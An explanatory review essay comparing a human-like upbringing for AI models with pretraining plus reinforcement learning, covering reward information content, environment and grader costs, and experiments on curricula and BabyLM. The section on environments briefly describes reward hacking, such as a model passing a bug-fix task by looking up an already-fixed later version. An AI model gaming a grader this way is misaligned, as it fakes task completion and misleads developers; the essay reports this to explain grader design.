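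On-policy distillation requires training a teacher model first, and the teacher's guidance isn't always good. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill* reports substantial noise in this guidance and traces most of the students' improvement to suppressing tokens that were already unlikely. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026), dense guidance from a teacher works better than sparse reward for passing on behaviour that a stronger model has already found, but worse for finding new behaviour.

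An AI teacher may therefore need few resources to pass on skills that some AI already has. It is less suitable for anyone who wants an upbringing to teach human values, because the learner would be raised by an AI imitating a caregiver. Any mistakes in the imitation would affect every pupil.

### How much information a reward carries

Direct reward optimisation avoids the wait for caregivers, but a score tells the learner very little. Researchers measure information in bits, and one bit is what the toss of a fair coin reveals. If a learner succeeds with probability p, then finding out whether it succeeded gives it, on average,

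−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The average information in a pass-or-fail reward is largest, at 1 bit per attempt, when the learner succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 per cent, it is about 0.08 bits. For a beginner guessing at the 20-step task, with a one-in-a-million chance of success, it is about 0.00002 bits. Showing the beginner the correct sequence would convey 20 bits, about a million times as much.

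In pretraining, a model is given the right answer at every token. A reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning may write more than 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared how much information the two methods provide. Specifying one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so that is the most a model can learn from one token at the start of pretraining. Later it can predict much of the text from context, and Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the reasoning model gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software jobs that take a person an hour or more, Ord guessed that it gains less than one bit per million tokens.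 Overall, he estimated that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

Turing pointed out that teaching a child a poem only by punishing wrong guesses would take many blows, because each blow conveys so little information. This favours a caregiver who can explain mistakes in words. At 3 bits per token, a 20-token explanation could convey up to 60 bits, provided that the learner understands the language.

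Ord notes that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn less from text than the text contains. Much of that text is also useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Developers could also raise the limit for reinforcement learning by giving partial credit. Ord and colleagues tested this and found that rewards with at least three checkable intermediate signals helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts. This gain is useful but tiny compared with a gap of 1,000 times or more. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) adds that people have to engineer such signals separately for each domain, whereas existing programs already provide the correct next token at every step.

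In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who at first agreed with Ord, tries to explain why reward works for language models despite carrying so little information. He argues that pretraining supplies a huge number of bits, but most of them concern things like the wording of a sentence in the middle of a document, while the single bit from a reward is entirely about whether the model did the task. He points out that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, and that models improve less when developers train them to predict their own successful attempts token by token. If only the number of bits mattered, the second method should work much better, because it supplies many more of them.

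An experiment from earlier the same year fits this explanation. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a model with more than 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on mathematical word problems from 76 to 91 per cent. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it only to 83 per cent, and matching the reward-trained model by this method took an update 100 to 1,000 times larger. The reward-trained model made about 90,000 attempts, so it received at most about 90,000 bits of information from its rewards, and the 26 bytes (208 bits) were enough to hold what it learned.

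Such a small change can't contain much mathematics, so the model must have had nearly all the ability already. Morris and colleagues note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Millidge limits his own argument in the same way, saying that reward can make small, very precise changes to a model but can't supply the bits needed to learn a language from nothing. Ord's calculation is therefore a good objection to the claim that reward alone is enough, but only a weak objection to using reward as a finishing stage.

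Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that developers need 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a trained model 100 times more computation per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Falling costs don't change Ord's ratio, but with so little data it is a rough guess.

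### What environments and graders cost

Training by reward also needs a place for the model to practise and a *grader*, usually a program, to score what it does. The place might be a copy of a software project with a failing test, or an imitation travel website where the model has to find the cheapest flat. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the startups that supply them, and report that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. A replica of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack could cost about $300,000. Replicas of simpler websites cost about $20,000 each, according to the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, which also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

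Much of the work goes into the grader. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the project in which somebody had already fixed it. "It takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking," one founder told them. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70 per cent. Training by reward therefore takes human labour to match tasks to the model's ability, even when nobody is trying to raise the model like a child.

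Computation adds to the bill. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, forecast that a typical attempt would soon run to 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, that is

500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

for each task in one training run, or $2,400 if developers use the task in five runs. They conclude that saving money on the tasks themselves is a false economy. Their company, Mechanize, sells training tasks, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The $15 is also what customers paid for a model's output, which may be well above what it costs a developer to produce.

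Other researchers use language models to build the environments. *EnvScaler* (2026) puts the cost at about $1 per environment, and *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports 1,118 environments for $302, or 27 cents each. The most expensive replicas therefore cost about a million times as much as the cheapest synthetic environments.

Cheap training environments have defects. Nearly a fifth of the GUI-GENESIS environments failed their own automatic check, but the developers still used them. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), checking and repairing a synthetic web environment took 18 minutes on average, and models trained in the repaired environments did better on outside tests than those trained in the unrepaired ones.

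He and colleagues found that generating each environment cost $4.10. With running costs included, the total was between $2.90 and $11.80, depending on the kind of task. Grading an attempt at a software task took 41 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for mathematics. They also estimated that a synthetic environment was worth about 70 per cent of a real one. With more than about nine synthetic environments for every real one, the model did worse than with the real ones alone. Automation has made environments much cheaper, but developers still need some that people have built or that already exist.

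### The two approaches on four measures

The cost of human labour is a weak reason to reject an upbringing. At $100 an hour, 5,000 hours of care would cost $500,000, less than the price of two of the $300,000 replicas. Barber and Denain cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. One billion dollars would pay for 2,000 such upbringings.

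Developers can reuse environments with the next model, whereas a new design needs the caregivers' time all over again unless recordings will do. A language model would also probably need its upbringing in addition to pretraining and environments. The more serious objections are the delay and that nobody knows what 5,000 hours of care would achieve.

The figures in the table below don't describe equally capable systems. The upbringing column combines facts about children with guesses about a hypothetical machine, while the other column describes existing models. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, estimates that the largest models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, several times what Olmo 3 used.

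| Measure | Human-like upbringing | Pretraining followed by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | Fewer than 100 million words by age 13 (estimate, for human children) | 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3 (measured); tens of trillions for the largest models (estimate, Potter); then less than 1 bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens of reinforcement learning (estimate, Ord) |
| Computation | Unknown | Roughly a million chip-hours to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 (calculated from measured figures); $480 per task in each reinforcement-learning run (estimate, Erdil and colleagues) |
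| Elapsed time | 31 weeks with one copy, 4 weeks with ten (illustration, using Byrnes's speculative speed-up) | About 47 days to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 (measured) |
| Human labour | 5,000 hours for each design (illustration) | $200 to $2,000 per task and up to about $300,000 per replica (prices reported in interviews, Barber and Denain); $0.27 to $4.10 per synthetic environment, with little labour (measured) |

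## Controlled experiments on the order of training data

Sorting the training data is the easiest part of an upbringing to copy, because it needs no caregiver or robot and hardly any extra computation. It is also the easiest part to test fairly, by training the same model on sorted and on shuffled data. Researchers have run versions of this experiment since the early 1990s, with conflicting results.

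### Starting small

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small network to predict the next word in an artificial language that shared some features of English. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, some verbs needed an object while others couldn't take one, and sentences could contain clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network's only memory was a copy of its internal state from the previous word.

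When Elman gave the network the whole language from the start, it failed, even on the sentences it had trained on. It sometimes matched a verb to a subject many words earlier and then got the agreement wrong between two neighbouring words. So he divided the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first phase had only simple sentences, the next three had 25, 50 and 75 per cent complex ones, and the last had only complex ones. This time the network learned the grammar and could apply it to new sentences.

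Elman didn't think children learn this way, because they "hear exemplars of all aspects of the adult language from the beginning". Instead, their memory and attention span grow. So in a second experiment he used the full language throughout and limited the network's memory. At first he wiped the memory after every third or fourth word, so the network could learn only short-range patterns. He then lengthened the interval in steps until he stopped wiping the memory at all. The first phase took 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the network eventually performed well on both old and new sentences. If children benefit in the same way, the benefit comes from their immaturity and doesn't require anyone to order what they hear.

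Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, trained the same type of network on similar languages, and it learned them without starting small. They also varied how closely the languages resembled English by adding limits based on meaning, such as which nouns can go with which verbs. As the languages became more like English, simplified sentences and limited memory began to hinder the network's learning.

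Elman repeated his failed run with several designs and settings, but those failures show only that a network couldn't learn under the conditions he tried. To show that starting small isn't necessary, Rohde and Plaut needed just one set of conditions in which a network could learn without it.

### Sorting pictures by difficulty

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 networks to classify images. They scored an image as easy if networks that hadn't trained on it usually classified it correctly. They varied the order of the images (easiest first, hardest first or random) and the pacing, meaning how many images a network started with and how quickly they added the rest. In their main experiments, they tried 180 pacing schedules with each order.

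In the random-order condition, the network began with a small random set of images and received more as training went on, unlike in ordinary shuffled training. If it did as well as a network that began with easy images, the benefit must have come from starting with a small set, whatever images it contained.

Many of these schedules beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 schedules would beat that average by luck even if the schedules made no difference. Wu and colleagues therefore did 540 ordinary runs, divided them into 180 groups of three, and took the best group as the standard to beat. None of the orders beat it by a statistically significant margin. The random order had the best average score on one of the two main image collections.

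Starting with easy images did help when training was short. Order made no difference after 50 or 100 passes through the images. After about five passes, the networks that started with easy images did better than the ordinary ones, and their lead was larger after only one pass. Language models are usually trained on each text only once, so this result could apply to them, although their single pass takes far more training steps than the 352 in the shortest of these runs.

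Training on the easiest images first also helped when many labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues scrambled 20 to 80 per cent of the labels, and networks trained this way did best by a large margin at every level. With 20 or 60 per cent scrambled, however, the best schedules in effect never used the mislabelled images. Those networks gained from leaving out bad data, which a developer can do without ordering the rest by difficulty.

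LeDoux's network learned to compute remainders only when the examples came in the same order on every pass. He objects that Wu and colleagues kept reshuffling the images within each stage, which he thinks cancelled out the effect of order. He may be right, but the effect he describes would favour any fixed order, including an arbitrary one.

Wu and colleagues warn against generalising from images to very different tasks, but an early test on language models gave a similar result. Campos (2021), in *Curriculum Learning for Language Modeling*, tried various curricula based on linguistic measures and found no compelling evidence that they improved training.

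### The same 300 billion tokens in four orders

Elgaar and Amiri ran a much longer test. They cut a large collection of text into samples of 2,048 tokens and trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens in four orders. One order was random. The other three went from low to high on one of these scores:

- *Age of acquisition* is the average age at which people learn the words in the sample.
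- *Word frequency* is how common those words are in English, on average.
- *Verb variety* is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. A sample with 100 verbs, 50 of them different, scores 50 ÷ √100 = 5.

They also trained a model with 1 billion parameters, but could afford to compare only random order and verb variety.

Sorting texts by age of acquisition did not put them in the order a child would meet them, because the scoring software gives a word an age of 0 if it isn't on the list of known ages. Program code, tables of numbers and foreign text are full of such words. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 words in a sample of code are missing from the list, and people learn the other 100 at an average age of nine. The sample scores 0.9, so the model trains on it long before a children's story whose words have an average age of five. The "early acquired"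 texts did include much code and structured data, along with conversational English. In the excerpts that Elgaar and Amiri published, a forum post about whether it's OK to buy cat food comes three-quarters of the way through the order.

The word-frequency order was even less like a childhood, because the models were trained on the rarest words first, whereas young children mostly hear common ones. The order still ran roughly from easy to hard for a language model, because models tend to predict code more accurately than ordinary prose. The experiment is therefore a good test of sorting text by a linguistic score, but not of giving a model the reading a child would get.

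Elgaar and Amiri tested the models' grammar with pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. One test, on questions with a missing object, used pairs like "She knows the boy that the dog chased" (correct) and "She knows who the dog chased the boy" (incorrect). Another, on phrases like "at least", used pairs like "No child ate more than two apples" (correct) and "No child ate at least two apples" (incorrect). The table shows how many percentage points each order scored above or below random order at the end of training.

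| Test and order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object, verb variety | +12.2 | +18.7 | +13.6 | +1.2 | −1.5 | +8.8 |
| Missing object, age of acquisition | +10.7 | +6.4 | +6.2 | +2.8 | 0.0 | +5.2 |
| Missing object, word frequency | +0.5 | +8.8 | −2.3 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| "At least", verb variety | −30.5 | −15.7 | −4.0 | −17.7 | +1.0 | −13.4 |
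| "At least", age of acquisition | −35.6 | +12.0 | −9.9 | −7.7 | −3.9 | −9.0 |
| "At least", word frequency | −26.4 | −0.5 | −31.7 | −14.8 | +3.5 | −14.0 |

Elgaar and Amiri highlight that verb variety raised scores by about 9 points on the first test and word frequency lowered them by about 14 points on the second. But verb variety lowered scores on the second test almost as much as word frequency did, so it didn't make the models better at grammar in general. Age of acquisition helped on one test and hurt on the other, and Elgaar and Amiri found no consistent advantage for it across the full set. At 410 million parameters, none of the three orders differed from random order by more than 4 points on either test.

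Even the large differences may be partly due to chance. Elgaar and Amiri selected these tests from a larger set because the differences were large, which raises the same problem as picking the best of 180 schedules. The results are also inconsistent across sizes, with age of acquisition 36 points below random at one size and 12 points above it at the next.

The orders had a clearer effect on how steadily the small models trained. In models of up to 70 million parameters, the estimated direction for reducing error tended to vary more from batch to batch under random order. In models of up to 160 million parameters, random order also led the final layer, which scores every possible next token, to rely too heavily on a few patterns late in training. At about the same time, the models' error stopped falling and began to rise. The sorted runs mostly avoided this. The difference had largely disappeared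 at 410 million parameters, and Elgaar and Amiri don't claim a lasting advantage at 1 billion.

This problem arises because the models are too small for so much text. Three hundred billion tokens is more than 21,000 per parameter for the smallest model and about 730 per parameter for the 410-million-parameter model. A developer with that much text would normally train a larger model, which would avoid most of the problem that sorting solved.

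To see whether direction mattered, Elgaar and Amiri also trained a 31-million-parameter model on text ordered from high verb variety to low. This model did not have the accuracy advantage that the low-to-high model had shown late in training. Because sorting by verb variety also sorts the text by subject, the result could mean that easy text should come first, or only that some subjects should.

They also looked for stages of development by taking 14 measurements of each network's parameters throughout training and using a statistical model to assign every point in training to one of five phases. The 14-million-parameter models went through the same sequence of phases in all four orders. Sorting changed how long each phase lasted and which text the models were trained on during it, but didn't seem to give them a new course of development.

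### When sorting helps

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, report better results. They trained more than 200 models, most with 500 million parameters and 10 billion tokens of web text. They sorted the text by six measures, including length, variety of vocabulary and compressibility. They compared the models' average scores on eight tests of language and common sense with those of a model trained on shuffled text.

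Most models trained on sorted data scored higher than the shuffled model early on, but the gap narrowed by the end. With the measures that worked best, they matched the shuffled model's highest score in 18 to 42 per cent fewer steps. The paper's headline figure of 45 per cent comes from a model that reached only 99.5 per cent of that score.

Zhang and colleagues got a longer-lasting gain by sorting only the first part of training. Their best model trained on 10 billion tokens sorted by vocabulary, then 10 billion shuffled, and scored 3.5 per cent higher than one trained only on shuffled text. When they continued training to 100 billion tokens, it was still about 3.1 points ahead. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 2.0 per cent from the same method after 40 billion tokens.

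Sorting might help only because it puts the worst text last, where a model never sees it if training stops at its best score. Zhang and colleagues tested this for three of their curricula by shuffling the text a sorted model had trained on before its best score, then training a new model on it. The new models beat the ordinary shuffled ones but not the sorted ones, so leaving out bad text explained part of the gain and order explained the rest.

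The gains are small, and the models were weak. One of the 500-million-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens scored 49 per cent on a test where guessing gives 50, and 19 per cent on a test where most questions have four options. But measuring and ordering 10 billion tokens cost less than $4, while training the 500-million-parameter model took about 84 hours on one graphics chip. If sorting cut that time by 18 per cent, it would save about 15 hours. For this kind of sorting, then, even the weak objection that the same resources would achieve more elsewhere seems wrong.

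The early lead that Zhang and colleagues found fits Wu and colleagues' finding that order helps when training is short. It is harder to reconcile with the results of Elgaar and Amiri, who saw little difference between orders in the first 60 billion tokens and found that later differences were smaller in larger models. The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. Two of the measures that worked well for Zhang and colleagues, length and compressibility, have little to do with when children learn words.

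Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, suspected that curricula often fail because people decide what counts as easy, so they based the order on measurements from a model instead. They first trained a model on shuffled text and, at ten points during training, calculated how each document would change its parameters. A document scored high if its change resembled the average change across all documents, which meant that learning from it would tend to help with the others. They then trained a new model on documents sorted by this score, so the method needs a complete training run before the main one.

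One study compared 13 curricula against random ordering on three versions of a 10-million-word collection. It used a 97-million-parameter Llama model, which predicts the next token, and a 126-million-parameter RoBERTa model, which fills in blanks. On one version, the best RoBERTa model averaged 59.2 per cent across a set of language tests, compared with 51.2 per cent for shuffled text. The largest gains from sorting by model-based scores were 12.4 points for RoBERTa and 4.6 points for Llama.

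Sorting from high scores to low did no better overall than sorting from low to high, so these gains don't show that a model should start with easy text. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that both directions help because they put similar documents in the same batch. If so, the model benefits from grouping, and calling the result a curriculum is misleading.

They also tried a more human order, from speech addressed to children to books written for adults. The model went through each stage twice, then never returned to it. On one version of the data, this order raised RoBERTa's score by 11.8 points, nearly as much as the best curriculum. But overall, sequences that dropped earlier material did worse than those that covered all the text on every pass. This fits Bengio and colleagues' rule that easy examples should stay in training.

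The comparisons with shuffled text are weak, however. Schoenegger and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of curriculum, data and model type. On two of the three versions of the data, the shuffled Llama model ended training with a higher error on unseen text than it started with. Part of Llama's apparent gain from sorting may therefore be due to shuffled training runs that went wrong.

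Order may also make learning more reliable without raising the best score. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), a language model learned to write designs for neural networks. Its best scores were mostly the same with shuffled examples as with a curriculum, but its scores varied much more between passes with shuffling. After one pass through shuffled examples, none of the 15 designs it produced worked.

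### Music, then poetry, then prose

*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (Nomura, 2026) followed the order of infant learning more closely. Babies respond to rhythm and intonation before they know any words, so Nomura trained models on piano performances, then English poetry, then Wikipedia articles. The music stage used 160 symbols for features including pitch, timing and loudness. Before the poetry stage, Nomura replaced the input and output layers for these symbols with untrained ones for English and kept the rest of the network.

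Nomura measured the results by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. After three passes through the prose, the smallest model had a perplexity of 349 if it had first trained on music and poetry, 17.5 per cent lower than the 423 it had otherwise. But the model that started with music and poetry had also trained for longer, and its advantage over a model given extra training on prose was only 5.0 per cent. In larger models trained until they had nearly stopped improving, the advantage averaged 5.5 per cent over five runs and ranged from 1.5 to 8.9 per cent.

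Even the 5.0 per cent is probably too high, because the comparison counts the time spent on poetry and prose but not on music, which the model could go through up to 200 times. Nomura also didn't train a model on poetry and prose without the music, or on all three in a different order. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny model can benefit from training on something else before prose, but not that the developmental order is responsible. Great music wasn't essential either, since simple tunes generated by a program worked as well as the piano performances when the model had three times as many of them.

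Nomura's models had between 33,000 and about 400,000 parameters. The smallest model that Elgaar and Amiri trained was about 35 times as large as Nomura's largest. Nomura acknowledges that only much larger experiments can show whether the benefit also occurs in models of a useful size.

### The order that models find for themselves

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied the order in which models acquire skills when nobody has arranged the training text to produce that order. Their *Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis* is that skills appear in a stable order across models, and that a skill that combines simpler ones appears after them.

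They wrote 91 short tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a word, putting it in capitals, or turning "run" into "running". The other 38 combined simple tasks, for example by turning "run" into "RUNNING". They gave the tasks to copies of ten models, saved at various points in the first trillion tokens of training, and recorded when each model first reached 80 per cent accuracy on each task. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and came from four families trained on different data.

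Liu and colleagues compared the resulting sequences by rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and around 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average across all 45 pairs of models was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. The models learned copying first, then simple operations on letters, then grammatical changes, then tasks that required knowledge, such as translation. They learned the hardest and most complicated tasks last.

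Combined skills usually appeared after their parts. In 54 of 76 cases the combined skill came no earlier than either part, in 19 it came before one of them, and in 3 before both. The agreement between models falls substantially if a skill counts as learned when a model reaches some fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed score. Some of the agreement also comes from models failing at the same tasks, because Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model never learned in joint last place.

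Putting easy text first may be unnecessary if models already learn from easy to hard when the text is shuffled. A shuffled batch contains both easy and hard examples, and a model early in training can start improving on the easy ones immediately. Wu and colleagues found evidence for this in experiments with images. Networks of similar designs learned the images in much the same order when training was shuffled, and showing them easy images first barely changed that order. Showing them hard images first made them learn the hard ones sooner, but with enough training the finished networks were about as accurate.

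But models that learn skills in a stable order may not be learning them as fast as they could. Pupils at every school may learn addition before multiplication, but a good timetable can still help them learn both sooner. A model may waste computation on examples it can't yet use, which could explain why Zhang and colleagues' sorted models were ahead early in training. Liu and colleagues observed models that other people had trained, and didn't test whether giving a model more practice at the parts of a skill would make the whole skill appear earlier.

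Schoenegger and colleagues also found that the models learned skills in a different order from children. The models could put words in capitals before they could reliably form plurals, while children use plurals in speech years before they can write capital letters. The order of training data should probably be based on what is easy for the model, as theirs was, rather than on what is easy for a child.

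A model trained on shuffled data can still learn easy examples before hard ones, but only if the data contains easy examples. Ordinary text has many of them, unlike the random strings of the parity task or a model's early attempts at a task with a sparse reward. The evidence that shuffling is usually good enough therefore applies to pretraining on text, but much less to reinforcement learning.

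## Experiments with child-sized data and simulated caregivers

Sorting a model's training text leaves its content and amount unchanged. Children learn from far less language than models do, hear some of it from people speaking directly to them, and can reply. Researchers have tested all three differences on small language models, mostly through the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023.

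### The rules of the contest

In the main BabyLM track, Strict, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words. A smaller track, Strict-Small, allows 10 million, which Warstadt and colleagues equate with the number of words a child hears in the first two to five years of life. The organisers want to understand how people learn language from so few words, and to let universities without large budgets do research on pretraining.

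The organisers also supply a corpus. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, describe a version with 29 million words of conversation with young children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles, 15 million of simplified Wikipedia and about 9 million of other conversation. Less than a third of it is talk with children, including the children's own words. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that the corpus contained racist and sexualised text and that models trained on it could produce hate speech. They released a cleaned version for the 2026 contest.

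The BabyLM Challenge at first limited the size of the training corpus but not how many times a model could train on it. The 2023 winner went through the 100-million-word corpus more than 450 times and the smaller one more than 2,000 times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that limit training to 1 billion words in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller one, counting repeats, which usually means ten passes through the corpus.

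In 2024 the organisers added a track for models trained on pictures as well as text. In 2025 they added an interaction track, in which a larger model could teach a smaller one, and in 2026 a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese.

### What the tests measure

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, like the ones Elgaar and Amiri used. Guessing scores 50 per cent, and individual people score about 89. To get a single score for language tasks, the organisers average BLiMP with other tests, including reading comprehension, knowledge of the world and keeping track of which objects are in which box.

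In 2025 they added a separate score for human-likeness. One of its tests uses *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂(probability the model gave the word)

A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 32 has a surprisal of 5 bits. People tend to read surprising words more slowly, so one test measures how well a model's surprisal predicts people's reading times. Another test compares the model's preferences with people's for forms of invented words. If "veed" were a verb, for example, its past tense might be "ved", "veeded" or "vode". A third compares the order in which a model learns words with the order in which children do.

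These tests measure correlations, so a model can score below zero. They don't measure ability, since a model could acquire words in exactly the order that children do and still know very few of them.

The word-learning test also had a technical problem. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* that the test scored their models on only one to five words, because the rest failed a check in the scoring program. The models' scores were either zero or around −80. If other entries had the same problem, their human-likeness scores may also depend on only a few words.

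### Grammar from a child's ration of words

The contest has shown that a language model can learn a lot of grammar from a child-sized corpus. In 2023 the winning model scored 85 per cent on BLiMP. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data, scored 84 per cent. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, reached 86.1 per cent, within 2.5 points of the human score.

Both winners achieved this through changes to the model or its training, rather than by imitating how children learn. In the 2023 model, each layer of the network could use the output of all the layers before it. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learned both by predicting the next word and by filling in blanks. Its team also chose its own training data, a third of which was the BabyLM corpus and the rest educational web pages and text written by another language model. These results are good evidence that developers can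 make models more sample-efficient by improving the model and its training method, without copying childhood.

The models still fell well short of children in other ways. On a test of world knowledge, most 2024 entries scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the best scored 58.4 per cent. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed models trained on up to 100 million words and found that they also struggled with rarer grammar. For example, they hardly beat chance at forming questions. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", the main verb's auxiliary, rather than "is", which comes first. Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children tended to follow the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary.

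More words of the same kind might not fix this. Bazin and colleagues found that much of the learning happened in the first 10 million words, and that models trained on 100 million words improved mainly at things they could already do fairly well.

### Curricula in four years of contests

Curriculum learning was the most popular approach in 2023. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried it, ranking sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how poorly a model predicted them. Some gradually enlarged the vocabulary or made the prediction task harder. Warstadt and colleagues judged these attempts "largely unsuccessful". One team tested a range of curricula against controls, found no widespread improvement, and won an award for a useful negative result.

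At least one model in this group did well, winning a track with looser rules. It trained on one source of text at a time, in an order that changed randomly on every pass. Its training data also included new examples made by joining passages in 40 different combinations. Its success therefore provides little evidence about whether easy text should come first.

Curricula were popular again in 2024. Hu and colleagues estimated how much each approach contributed to an entry's average score, allowing for the entry's other approaches and for differences between teams. New training objectives were associated with a gain of 4.5 points, new datasets with a gain of 4.8 and new architectures with a gain of 3.5, while curriculum learning was associated with a loss of 3.6. If curricula made no difference, an effect at least that large would occur by chance about 5.5 per cent of the time, just above the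 usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because teams chose their own methods and those with more computing power tended to score higher. A team with little computing power may have picked a curriculum because it needs almost no extra, in which case the estimate would partly reflect that shortage.

In 2025, for the third time, curriculum learning was the most common approach but lost to entries with new architectures and training objectives. The smaller track's winner on language tasks learned by filling in blanks, and an algorithm chose which words to hide based on how hard they currently were for the model to predict. Bazin and colleagues count this, and a similar method in the larger track's winner, as a curriculum too, one driven by the model. The influence-based ordering that Schoenegger and colleagues tried is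 another example. Bazin and colleagues conclude that hand-designed curricula don't reliably help, while those based on a model's own progress can make a substantial difference, though they may have little to do with how children learn.

Passage length is another exception. When the organisers trained GPT-BERT as a baseline for the 2025 contest, they used passages of 128 tokens for the first 60 per cent of training, 256 for the next 20 per cent and 512 for the rest. They did not compare this with using one length throughout, but an entrant in a Chinese version of the contest did.

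*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 teams that trained models on up to 102 million words of Chinese. One team limited its training sequences to 32 tokens for two passes through the data, 64 for three and 128 for five, then used the full-length text for 20 more. Its model averaged 60.99 on language understanding, compared with 59.70 for a similar model trained without these stages. The gain was small but enough to win the language-understanding track, where 59.70 would have come fourth. The method somewhat resembles childhood, since parents use shorter sentences with younger children, but nobody had sorted the text by what a child would understand.

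The overall winner of the Chinese contest gained much more from changing the content. Its developers added 6.76 million words of grammar examples and statements about how characters are pronounced and put together, and had the model predict pronunciations during pretraining. It scored 91.56 on tests of characters, compared with 55.71 for the winner on language understanding. It could also judge whether two characters sounded alike when the added statements hadn't covered that pair. Song and colleagues conclude that ordinary text for children contains little of this knowledge and that developers have to supply it. In that respect, the winning method resembled a school lesson more than the staged training did.

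### Speech addressed to children

*Child-directed speech* is the way caregivers talk to young children. It has many questions and sentence fragments, and a fairly small vocabulary. Caregivers also tend to say the same thing several ways in a row, as in "Where's your shoe? Can you find your shoe? Go and get it."

The first results with child-directed speech were very promising. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues recount that in 2021 Huebner and colleagues trained a model with 5 million parameters on 5 million tokens of it. They tested the model on Zorro, which resembles BLiMP but uses only words that occur in conversations with children. It did as well as a model with 125 million parameters that had been trained on 30 billion words.

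Part of the success may have come from matching the test to the training material, and later comparisons were less favourable. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) trained models on either child-directed language or Wikipedia, in English, French and German. They used two training objectives and three grammar tests, and got inconsistent results. In a study of German, Bunzeck and colleagues found that models trained on text resembling child-directed speech were generally worse at grammar than models trained on books, but moderately better on some tests of individual words.

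The best result for a developmental curriculum comes from Salhan and colleagues in 2024. They trained models on child-directed speech in English, French, German, Chinese and Japanese, presented in orders inspired by child development. The curricula improved the models' grammar scores, and the models beat others trained on Wikipedia by more than 10 per cent. The Wikipedia comparison changes both the text and its order, so it can't separate their effects. It does suggest that child-directed speech may be more useful in a suitable order than when shuffled, and that testing the text and its order separately could miss this.

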